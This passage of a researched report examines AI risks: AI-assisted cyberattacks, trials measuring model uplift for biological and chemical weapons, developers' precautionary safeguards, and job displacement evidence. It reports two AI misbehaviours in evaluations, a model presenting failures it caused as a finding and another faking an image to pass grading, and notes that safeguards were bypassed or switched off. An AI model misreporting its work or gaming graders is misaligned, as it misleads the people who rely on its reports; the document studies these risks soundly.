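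Claude Opus 4.5, which came out the same month as the disclosure, averaged only 11 of the 32 steps on AISI's range. GTG-1002 therefore found a use for these models while they were still far from completing the range on their own. As in long-running scams, human supervision can make up for much of a model's unreliability. A state that already has skilled hackers gains mainly because each of them can handle more targets. Analysts who studied the campaign found that its tools were unsophisticated and largely open source, but considered its volume and coordination new.

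The clearest sign of wider use came on 24 November 2026, when the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with organisations in several sectors reporting incidents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were adapting software designed for authorised security testing and combining it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave attackers no abilities they could not already have had.

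Three weeks earlier, the NCSC's chief executive had warned that an "unprecedented rise" in incidents was coming. Officials then said that software makers were fixing far more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two statements are compatible if attackers were mostly using AI on old weaknesses and had not yet exploited many of the newly discovered flaws. Neither includes figures for the rise or the losses. As with fraud, investigators can also miss AI's involvement or assume it.

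The autumn attacks increased expected harm mainly by raising the number of attempts. That takes much less capability than finding zero-days in a hardened browser, and cheap open models were apparently good enough. AI therefore made intrusion more common at a capability level well below the one at which Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, though that level depended heavily on software that people had built around the models. Organisations that had not fixed known weaknesses were exposed first. Nothing in the NCSC's account suggests that attackers had yet done to a real company what Astra did to "Zero Energy", where the controls were stronger and the model had to find its own way in.

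## Biological and chemical weapons

Attempts to make biological or chemical weapons are much slower and rarer than attempts to break into a network, which an agent can repeat within minutes of failing. But a single successful weapon could kill a great many people, especially if it released a disease that spreads from person to person.

Suppose someone attempts an attack once every two years, and a successful attack would kill a million people. With a 0.1% chance of success, the expected harm is 500 deaths a year. A model that raised the chance to 0.2% would double that, even though 998 of every 1,000 attempts would still fail. An experiment would need more than 30,000 people in each group to detect this change reliably. Researchers therefore use safer and easier tasks, on which more people succeed, and then have to judge what the results imply about real attacks.

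Researchers also disagree about what holds attackers back. An attacker has to choose a germ, toxin or chemical, obtain materials and equipment, and produce, prepare and release the weapon, all without getting caught. Many researchers think the physical work, where a model can only advise, depends largely on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. One example is knowing by sight when cells are unhealthy. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, even a very knowledgeable model may help a beginner only a little.

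### Known weapons and new ones

How capable a model must be also depends on whom it helps and with what. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates two cases. In the first, a model significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon. In the second, a well-funded team uses the model in place of a world-leading specialist to develop a new weapon whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19.

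To help a novice, a model needs to explain existing knowledge accurately and patiently. To replace a leading specialist, it would also need to produce original ideas and discard the bad ones. Carlini's first version of his ranking, in which bioweapons require systems better than people at nearly everything, is closer to the specialist case. His later example, in which a model guides an untrained person with access to a laboratory, is a case of helping a novice, and most of the controlled trials have tested something similar.

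### Early trials on paper

In the first trials, people wrote plans, which experts then graded. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describes a 2024 study in which RAND, an American research organisation, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. The viability of the plans did not differ significantly (p = 0.64, meaning that if the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about two times in three). In early 2024, OpenAI compared GPT-4 with internet access alone among 100 biologists and students. The model improved their accuracy slightly, but again the difference was not significant.

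These results were weak evidence of safety even for the models of the time, because a trial with 15 teams will miss all but very large effects. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) criticise existing company studies for small samples and missing control groups. They argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, so a trial should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. Failing to find an effect proves little, so a developer who wants to claim safety should also show that any effect is small enough to ignore.

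By contrast, in Anthropic's trial before the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with the model scored 2.53 times as high as the comparison group, according to Gupta and colleagues. Such trials had only about eight to ten participants. They measured the quality of a document, which a model can improve without making its user any better at laboratory work.

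### Novices in a laboratory

The largest test of laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

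Over eight weeks, participants worked alone with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the work or told them which materials to use. The researchers counted participants as successful if they completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five people without them (6.6%).

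So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need roughly 450 people in each group to detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with the 95% reliability that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend.

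The models helped with parts of the work. Participants who had them were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. They also succeeded at growing cells more often (68.8%, compared with 55.3% of participants without a model), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers later pooled all five tasks and estimated that a model makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

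The top of that range is perhaps the most useful result. It makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models turned beginners into competent virologists, but it does not rule out a doubling. In the example of one attempt every two years, a doubling would mean 500 more expected deaths a year.

Five people succeeded without any AI, so inexperience did not stop everyone. However, they had advantages that an attacker might lack. The laboratory was fully equipped, the materials were in stock, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project.

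### Novices at a computer

A second trial tested similar models on biology problems that people can solve at a computer, and found a large effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 novices for *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, either with models or with only the internet.

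Across eight sets of tasks, novices using AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, with a plausible range from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The comparison with experts may overstate the novices' advantage, because the novices had plenty of time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI.

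Models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. The novices therefore failed to use some of the models' ability, because they asked poor questions or rejected good answers. Safeguards were not much of an obstacle, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty obtaining information that could be misused.

### Why good test scores did little at the bench

The difference between the two trials is striking because the models already did very well on written questions about laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues cite a test of practical virology problems on which the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even in the experts' own specialities. Yet novices who had access to models of that generation during eight weeks in the laboratory gained little from them.

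Part of the explanation is that the expert who writes a test question has already identified the problem and described it in the right vocabulary, and the test ends once the model gives the right answer. A novice may not know what has gone wrong, which details matter or whether the answer makes sense. Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, and that 40% of those with access to models never uploaded a picture for analysis. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that some techniques are easier to learn by watching.

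Another explanation is that the models were often wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reread the participants' conversations and found frequent errors in the models' advice, including wrong materials and a wrong method for one of the tasks. A 2026 model gave the correct recommendations. The errors fit the original researchers' observation that people with models ordered materials for that task sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones.

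If novices failed mainly because of bad advice, better models could remove the obstacle without anyone improving their manual skills. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that inexperience is a weak defence, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. But a correct answer in a rerun conversation doesn't show that a novice would have understood and followed it. A new laboratory trial with current models would be much better evidence.

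Test scores have continued to rise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a score of 0.58 on a version of the virology test on which experts averaged 0.221. But testers found that the model produced over-optimistic plans and invented some of its figures, and that users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of its errors. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests for similar reasons that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from models than complete novices. If so, the laboratory trial tested some of the people least able to benefit.

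### What an uplift trial should have to show

Results this mixed are hard to base a decision on unless someone defines beforehand what would count as dangerous. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, proposed such criteria in July 2026. Participants must have a little relevant training but no degree in the field, and the exercise must cover the main stages of an attack meant to cause at least 100 casualties. The central criterion is "material uplift", meaning uplift that is statistically significant and large enough to matter.

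Researchers tried the criteria on an unreleased model by having 527 participants write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group had only the internet, and another had the model from the start. A third group planned with the internet on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second, so that the researchers could measure help with improving a plan separately from help with writing one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

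An improvement counted as material only if it reached at least 10% of a rating scale and appeared both when the model helped from the start and when it helped with revisions. To exceed the overall threshold, a model also had to meet other criteria. For example, at least 10% of the plans had to include expert-quality instruction, and the experts' estimates of success had to exceed rates based on real past attempts.

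The model met the criterion for material uplift only in the radiological exercise. Experts judged the model's instruction to be of at least expert quality in 69% of the chemistry plans and 19% of the biology plans, yet neither field showed material uplift. Expert-sounding answers are therefore poor evidence that a model gives people more help than they could find elsewhere. After Amazon added safeguards and tested the model again, it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

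These criteria make results easier to compare and give a clear pass or fail, but they are better at preventing false alarms than at catching real dangers. The improvement has to be statistically significant in two separate comparisons, after a strict correction for the number of ratings. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this type of correction can hide real risks. The biological exercise compared 49 people who had the model from the start with 90 who did not, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are only predictions.

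The choice of baseline can undermine a trial too. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices spent five hours planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, although it said the result was not statistically significant. But comparing two models can't show whether both are far more helpful than a search engine.

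### Help for experts

Trained scientists already have the practical skills that novices lack, so a model may help them more even if it only saves time. Anthropic's evidence about trained scientists comes mainly from small exercises. In one for Mythos 5.1, five biologists, two of them experts in plant disease, worked with specialists in language models to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell which plans came from the experts, and the best team without an expert beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

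Five teams are too few to support a firm conclusion, and designing a defence differs from making a weapon. Experts' ratings also vary widely. Two chemistry experts judged Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero for usefulness. No expert has yet judged any of Anthropic's models comparable to a world-leading specialist.

Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that the earlier Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for new weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought the model could probably speed up a well-funded team of experts and materially increase their chance of success. A model below the threshold can therefore still raise expected harm considerably. For example, raising an expert team's chance of success from 10% to 15% would matter even if the team still needed its specialists.

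The wording of the threshold makes this possible. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic changed the threshold from whether a model could "significantly help" to whether it could "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 sounds close to significant help. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, notes that the later decision depended mostly on people's judgement of the model's weaknesses in open-ended work. Such judgement is a weak basis for a conclusion if the experts disagree as much as the three chemists did.

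*Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five real cases that also involve scientists, who used Claude for research that could have contributed to a biological weapon. Such research may have legitimate purposes too, so the cases don't establish that anyone intended harm. They also don't show that novices aren't trying, because scientists' requests may look more serious.

### Safeguards before proof

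When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, even though it had not determined that the model needed them. Opus 4 had done clearly better in tests than its predecessor, so Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for the protections. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes classifiers, which are separate systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones, and monitoring for attempts to get around them. The company also introduced more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model.

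OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks. The company treated the system as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, though it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It later did the same with GPT-5.

Precautionary activation means treating a capability threshold as crossed because the developer can't show that the model is still below it. The best argument for it is that missing filters could contribute to mass deaths, whereas unnecessary filters inconvenience some users. A developer also can't take back advice that the model has already given.

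Waiting for proof would also take too long. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after the experiment ended, and by then developers had released stronger models. Anthropic adds that activating the protections early gave it time to develop and test them before it needed them.

A filter strict enough to stop a careful attacker will also block some medical researchers, because dangerous biology often looks like medicine. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. Filters help only where the developer uses them. The Next Web reports that Anthropic left its bioweapon filters off for 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months.

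### Whether the threshold can be wrong

Critics can object that precautionary activation makes a threshold unfalsifiable, meaning no result could show the developer to be wrong. The developer activates the safeguards not only when a model does well in tests but also when the tests are unclear, and then nobody finds out whether the model was dangerous. After Opus 4 came out, a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that has reached the threshold differs from one that Anthropic only treats as having reached it.

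According to the article, Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its next level of protection, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. It then released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the original policy. But outsiders can't easily hold a developer to promises that depend on a model crossing a threshold if the developer never says that a model has crossed it.

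Tests can show that a model falls below the threshold, so the objection is too strong if it denies this. Anthropic had decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model before Opus 4, did not need ASL-3 protections, and it said it might remove them from Opus 4 if further tests put that model below the threshold. Criteria like those of Gupta and colleagues could make such a decision possible by stating in advance which result would justify it. But the trial would have to be large enough to detect a real danger, or a developer could remove safeguards that were still needed.

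But once safeguards are in place, a developer has less reason to find out whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic says it may then spend less time on that question, and in June it called the question "less load-bearing" for its overall assessment of risk. This is reasonable for a company that intends to keep its safeguards either way, but it is less helpful to governments and other developers that have to decide whether to require or adopt similar ones.

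In February 2026, Anthropic described biology as a "zone of ambiguity", in which its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, and laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade others to act, but admitted that its own uncertainty makes the case for action weak.

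The same uncertainty remained in September. The summary of the Mythos 5.1 system card states that the model has the capabilities in the lower threshold, which means it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. The detailed section is less definite, describing earlier models as "conservatively treated" as having those capabilities and calling it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether any model passes.

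## Large-scale job displacement

An employer who replaces a worker with a model has to deal with the consequences of the model's mistakes. A fraudster can ignore the thousands of people who don't reply to a scam message, but a company that sends out wrong invoices has to correct them and may lose customers. The model must therefore do most of the tasks in a job acceptably. Its total cost, including the time people spend checking its work, must also be lower than the worker's wage. Someone must also be accountable for mistakes. An auditor who approves false accounts can lose their licence, for example, and a company can't transfer that responsibility to software.

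These demands explain why mass unemployment seemed to need more capable models than phishing or surveillance. But Carlini believed the models of March 2025 could already displace a significant number of workers, and that artists, copy-editors and translators were already suffering. He thought models would have to be much better before a large share of the population couldn't find work at all. Because this is a structural harm, its timing also depends on what employers, customers and governments do.

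### From one task to the unemployment rate

Automating a task, removing a job, hiring fewer people and raising unemployment are four different events, and each can happen without the next. Carlini gives the example of a bank's telephone line, where a model might handle 70% of the usual questions. Suppose the bank employs 130 people to answer calls, and the other 30% of calls take twice as long as the simple ones. The simple calls then occupy 70 people and the complicated ones 60. A model that handled every simple call would automate 70% of the calls but only 54% of the work.

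The bank could now manage with 60 people, and it could reach that number without layoffs. If 30% of the staff left each year and the bank hired no replacements, 91 would remain after one year and 64 after two. The people harmed would be those the bank would otherwise have hired, many of whom would never know they had missed out on a job.

A large fall in hiring can leave unemployment almost unchanged for some time, because official statistics count people as unemployed only if they are looking for a job. Someone who finds other work, goes back to university or gives up looking doesn't raise the rate.

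### When automation pays

A model that can do a task may still cost more than the worker. Svanberg, Li and colleagues tested how often this happens in *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), a study of computer vision, software that interprets images. In one example, a small bakery's five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera system for this task would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to develop and maintain. Across the US economy, only 23% of the wages companies paid for visual tasks that the technology could do went to tasks that would have been cheaper to automate.

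Language models weaken this obstacle, because one general model can do thousands of tasks and its developer spreads the cost over millions of customers. Checking the output is often the larger expense. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, a test of professional work from OpenAI, consider an expert who tries a model first, reviews the result, and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. With a single try, this saves money if:

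*chance of an acceptable result > (cost of the model + cost of checking) ÷ cost of doing the task by hand*

If a task takes an expert seven hours by hand and a model's attempt takes one hour to check, a nearly free model saves money once it succeeds more than one time in seven, so it can be worth buying even if it usually fails. But the employer still needs the expert to check every result and do the tasks the model fails. Replacing the expert would require a model so reliable that nobody has to check its work, or that someone paid less can check it.

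Job displacement also depends on the model's price. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) argues that many tasks already don't justify paying for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available. For those tasks, a new frontier model changes little until an equally good one becomes cheap.

### Why automating most of a job may not remove it

The arithmetic that makes long attack chains fail also protects some jobs. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer described production in which a mistake at any step reduces the value of the whole product. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If *q* is how well someone or something performs each step, on a scale from 0 to 1, then:

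*value of the product = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × value if every step is perfect*

If a model does nine of the ten steps in making a product perfectly but the tenth only half as well as it should, the product is worth half as much. A person who does the tenth step perfectly doubles the product's value. That work is worth more when the other nine steps are done well, so automating them can raise the person's pay until a model can do the tenth step too. A worker in such a job might see years of rising productivity and pay before the job disappears.

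Cheaper production can also create work by increasing demand. The economist James Bessen found that machines removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of weavers in the US grew because people bought much more cloth. If the labour in a product and its price both fall by half, employment stays the same when customers buy twice as much. It grows if they buy more than that and shrinks if they buy less. Companies might well want several times as much software as they have now, but few people want more than one tax return a year.

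### When wages collapse

Even if demand grows, machines may do the additional work. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, models an economy in which every product requires many tasks, from simple to complex, and machines gradually become able to do more of them. At first this helps workers, because machines supply the automated tasks in abundance, which makes the tasks that only people can do scarce and valuable. But as automation continues, workers crowd into fewer of those tasks, until there are too few to occupy everyone and some people have to compete directly with machines.

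In a simple version of the model, where people and machines are equally good at automated tasks, that point comes when:

*share of tasks automated = K ÷ (K + L)*

Here *K* is the amount of work all the machines can do, and *L* is the amount all the people can do. If machines can do four times as much as people, the critical share is 80%. The table shows wages below and above that share, assuming that the number of machines is fixed and that tasks are poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). Output and wages both start at 1.

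| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 1.0 |

Wages more than double as machines take over the first 60% of tasks, then fall back to their original level as machines take over the next 20%. Output rises by a quarter during that second stage, but the owners of the machines receive all of that increase, plus the income that workers lose. Rising wages in a half-automated economy would therefore be poor evidence that workers were safe.

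The turning point moves if companies build more machines. The turning point would be 90% if machines could do nine times as much work as people. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment. Wages could rise forever if automation were slow enough and people could always do some more complex task. If people can only do tasks up to some level of complexity, wages collapse once machines reach that level.

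The economic model leaves out unemployment because it assumes that wages adjust until everyone has work and that people move freely between tasks. In practice, a bookkeeper can't become a nurse within a month, so people could lose jobs well before the average wage began to fall. Nobody knows what share of tasks machines can do today, so the critical share is useful for understanding the process but not for predicting when it will happen.

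### How well models do paid work

GDPval comes closest to measuring how well models do single tasks across the economy. It covers 44 occupations in the nine largest US sectors, and professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks from their own work. On a public set of 220 tasks, other experts compared a model's result with a professional's without being told which was which. In 2025, they rated the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the professional 47.6% of the time.

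Newer models score far higher on the public tasks. Mercor, a company that hires experts to build tests for AI models, lists scores of 79% to 86% for five models released in 2026. The same models score only 58% to 65% on Mercor's extended version of the benchmark. Fable 5 scored lowest of the five on the public tasks and highest on the extended version. The lower scores may only mean that the new tasks are harder, but the change in ranking suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the public tasks.

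Scores are much lower when the model has to deliver a finished project. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers 240 projects, most of them from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The average project had taken a professional 29 hours and cost $633. A model succeeds only if human evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's and think a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

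By July 2026 Fable 5 had raised the best score to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Part of the improvement came from better supporting software, including a second agent that reviewed each result as a demanding client would.

Trying Fable 5 first on every project could cost a client more than it saves. The testers allowed the model to spend up to $150 per project. If its chance of success doesn't depend on a project's price, the client would avoid paying a freelancer $633 in 15.8% of cases, saving an average of $100 per project. The client would also have to check the work. A client who knew which kinds of project suited the model could do much better.

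In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 14.5 hours at 50% success on software tasks, with a plausible range of 6 to 98 hours. The range is wide because the test had few tasks that were too hard for the model. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on METR's choice of methods. Estimates of the time horizon have therefore become less precise as it has reached lengths that matter to employers.

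Epoch AI tested models more directly, on its own employees' work. An early attempt in February 2026 failed completely, although the researcher whose job was tested expected models to succeed by the end of the decade. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six models on 11 tasks, including designing graphics and planning research. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff. Even so, a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not produce an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

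Epoch repeated the test in November with the newest models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. One exception was a basic chart-making task, which Epoch had dropped from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step.

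### Why the scores disagree

A model can match professionals on most GDPval tasks and still fail five freelance projects in six, partly because each GDPval request contains the full context and the model answers once. Employees usually have to find out what the client wants, learn what colleagues have already tried and notice when the instructions are wrong. GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on communication between people, specialised company software or extensive tacit knowledge. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls the approach of predicting automation from such benchmarks fundamentally flawed.

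The standard of success differs too. An expert comparing two documents may prefer the model's because it is clearer, even if both need correcting, but a client paying for a building plan needs the measurements to be right. This difference can be large. In Epoch's result, work that met 65% of the criteria was still unacceptable.

Whether a model can do a task depends as much on the kind of work as on its length. METR's method assumes that the longer a task takes people, the harder it is for models, which holds reasonably well for programming. But the Center for AI Safety found that models did about as well on long freelance projects as on short ones. Models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some pieces of digital art in minutes. A 14-hour horizon in programming therefore doesn't mean that a model can do a randomly chosen 14-hour project.

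Automated grading can widen the gap further. An AI judge that the Center had adjusted to match human ratings of older models put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, almost three times the rate human graders found. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, while the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. Graders could catch this only by opening the file and looking at the geometry.

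For predicting displacement, GDPval is most useful for estimating how much one worker could produce with a model's help. The Remote Labor Index is better for judging whether a client could do without the worker, at least for freelance work. Scores on both are rising quickly. On AutomationBench, another test of professional work, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 41.4% for its September model, compared with 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had tested only in June.

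### Cheaper and good enough

These tests may still understate displacement, because a model doesn't have to match a professional to replace one. Carlini points out that banks make callers go through long automated menus even though most callers would rather talk to a person. The menus are cheaper, and some callers find their answer or give up. A model that replaced both the menus and the staff could give worse answers than the staff and still save the bank money, because customers would bear much of the harm from bad answers.

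Customers may also choose the worse service themselves. If a professional translation costs $200 and a model's costs $2, the model's is the better purchase for anyone who expects its errors to cost less than $198. Most internal documents meet that condition, but many contracts don't. Carlini guesses that a model's output would be good enough for 95% of the text people need translated. He thinks some customers will always pay for a human touch, but that they support only a tiny fraction of jobs.

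The Remote Labor Index would count such a translation as a failure if it were worse than the professional's, even if the client bought it. Its 15.8% is therefore closer to a lower limit on the share of projects for which some client might use a model instead of a person. The true share depends on how many clients would accept poorer work at a much lower price, which the test doesn't measure.

Buyers can also accept poor work by mistake. A person given an impossible task will usually say so or ask for help, but Carlini warns that a model may carry on and fail without telling anyone. An employer that discovers the failures later might rehire people, so some early job losses could be temporary, though the original employees may have left the profession by then.

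### Young workers and missing jobs

Displacement should appear first in hiring, particularly for junior jobs, where much of the work consists of well-defined tasks that someone else checks. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for it in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using records from ADP, which runs payroll for millions of Americans. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI (those in which models can do or speed up many tasks) fell by 13% after late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate work, and it hardly appeared where they used AI as an assistant.

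Critics have offered other explanations. US interest rates rose steeply from March 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back before language models could do much of the work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly dealt with this by comparing workers within the same company, which controls for anything that affects all of its staff equally. But a company short of money may well stop hiring junior programmers first.

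Broader studies found much smaller effects. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale compared how quickly the mix of US occupations was changing with how quickly it changed during earlier periods of new technology, and found no discernible disruption. Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and ruled out average effects of chatbots larger than about 1% on pay or hours. These findings don't contradict a sharp fall in employment among young people in a few occupations, because that group is too small to change a national average much. The studies also covered models far weaker than those of late 2026.

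AI may be affecting pay as well as employment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, using records of what people do with Claude. After 2023, real wage growth fell by 6.7% in occupations with heavy AI use, with no detectable effect on employment. They estimate that 5.8 million workers are losing a total of $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each. They conclude that companies are holding down pay instead of cutting staff, which is almost the reverse of what the payroll study found.

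The details make AI a less convincing cause. Service workers had the largest decline, 24.3%, and the highest earners had no significant decline, even though models are best at the office work that high earners do. Low-paid workers had also received unusually large raises when employers were short of staff after the pandemic, so a return to normal could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

The largest recent estimate comes from a November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. It found that the US had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million that the 2005 to 2019 trend would have produced. According to the report, the gap comes from employers not hiring rather than from layoffs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) adds that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while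 the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs.

The report's researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole gap, and again mention interest rates and the end of pandemic-era hiring. The timing supports their caution, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, only a month before the decline began, and few companies could have reorganised their work around it by then. The estimate also assumes that a pre-pandemic trend would have continued.

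Job advertisements give somewhat better evidence because they can be split by how widely an industry uses AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of postings in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share across the broader economy hardly changed. One would expect this pattern if models were taking over junior work, but the effect is modest and the industries differ in other ways.

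Productivity figures are unlikely to settle the question soon. If AI did all the work of the 1.5 million missing employees, it would add only about 1% to output per worker over more than three years. US productivity growth normally varies by more than that from one year to the next.

### Unemployment above 10%

Carlini forecast at least a 10% chance that US unemployment would pass 10% by March 2030. The rate was 4.2% when he made the forecast and 4.4% at the end of 2025. In November 2026, Irwin and Brown still saw AI's possible effects more in slower hiring than in unemployment. In a labour force of about 170 million, a rise from 4.4% to 10% would put another 9.5 million people out of work. If each of the 1.5 million missing jobs had left one person unemployed, that would account for less than one percentage point of the unemployment rate.

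The forecast's "at least" 10% chance is also no higher than the historical baseline. US unemployment has passed 10% twice since monthly records began in 1948, in 1982–83 and in 2020, and about one in seven five-year periods since 1948 includes at least one month above 10%. An ordinary recession or another pandemic could make the forecast come true. A rise in unemployment would be easier to attribute to AI if it were concentrated in occupations where models do the work, and if output held up as employment fell.

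Some published scenarios would bring US unemployment much of the way to 10%. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes Anthropic's three scenarios for the US labour market, including the possible loss of a fifth of white-collar jobs within four years. By the Burning Glass count, that would be 6.4 million jobs. If everyone who lost one stayed unemployed, the unemployment rate would rise by almost four points, to about 8%. It would pass 10% only if a broader definition of white-collar work made a fifth of those jobs a larger number, or if more jobs were lost as these people spent less and other businesses suffered.

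The effect of job losses on unemployment depends as much on their speed as on their total. In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million US workers (range 6 million to 16 million) may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade. They think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces. If 1.1 million workers had to change occupations each year and each spent six months looking for work, about 550,000 would be unemployed at any time, adding only 0.3 percentage points to the unemployment rate. If all 11 million lost their jobs within a few months, the rate would rise by more than six points and pass 10%.

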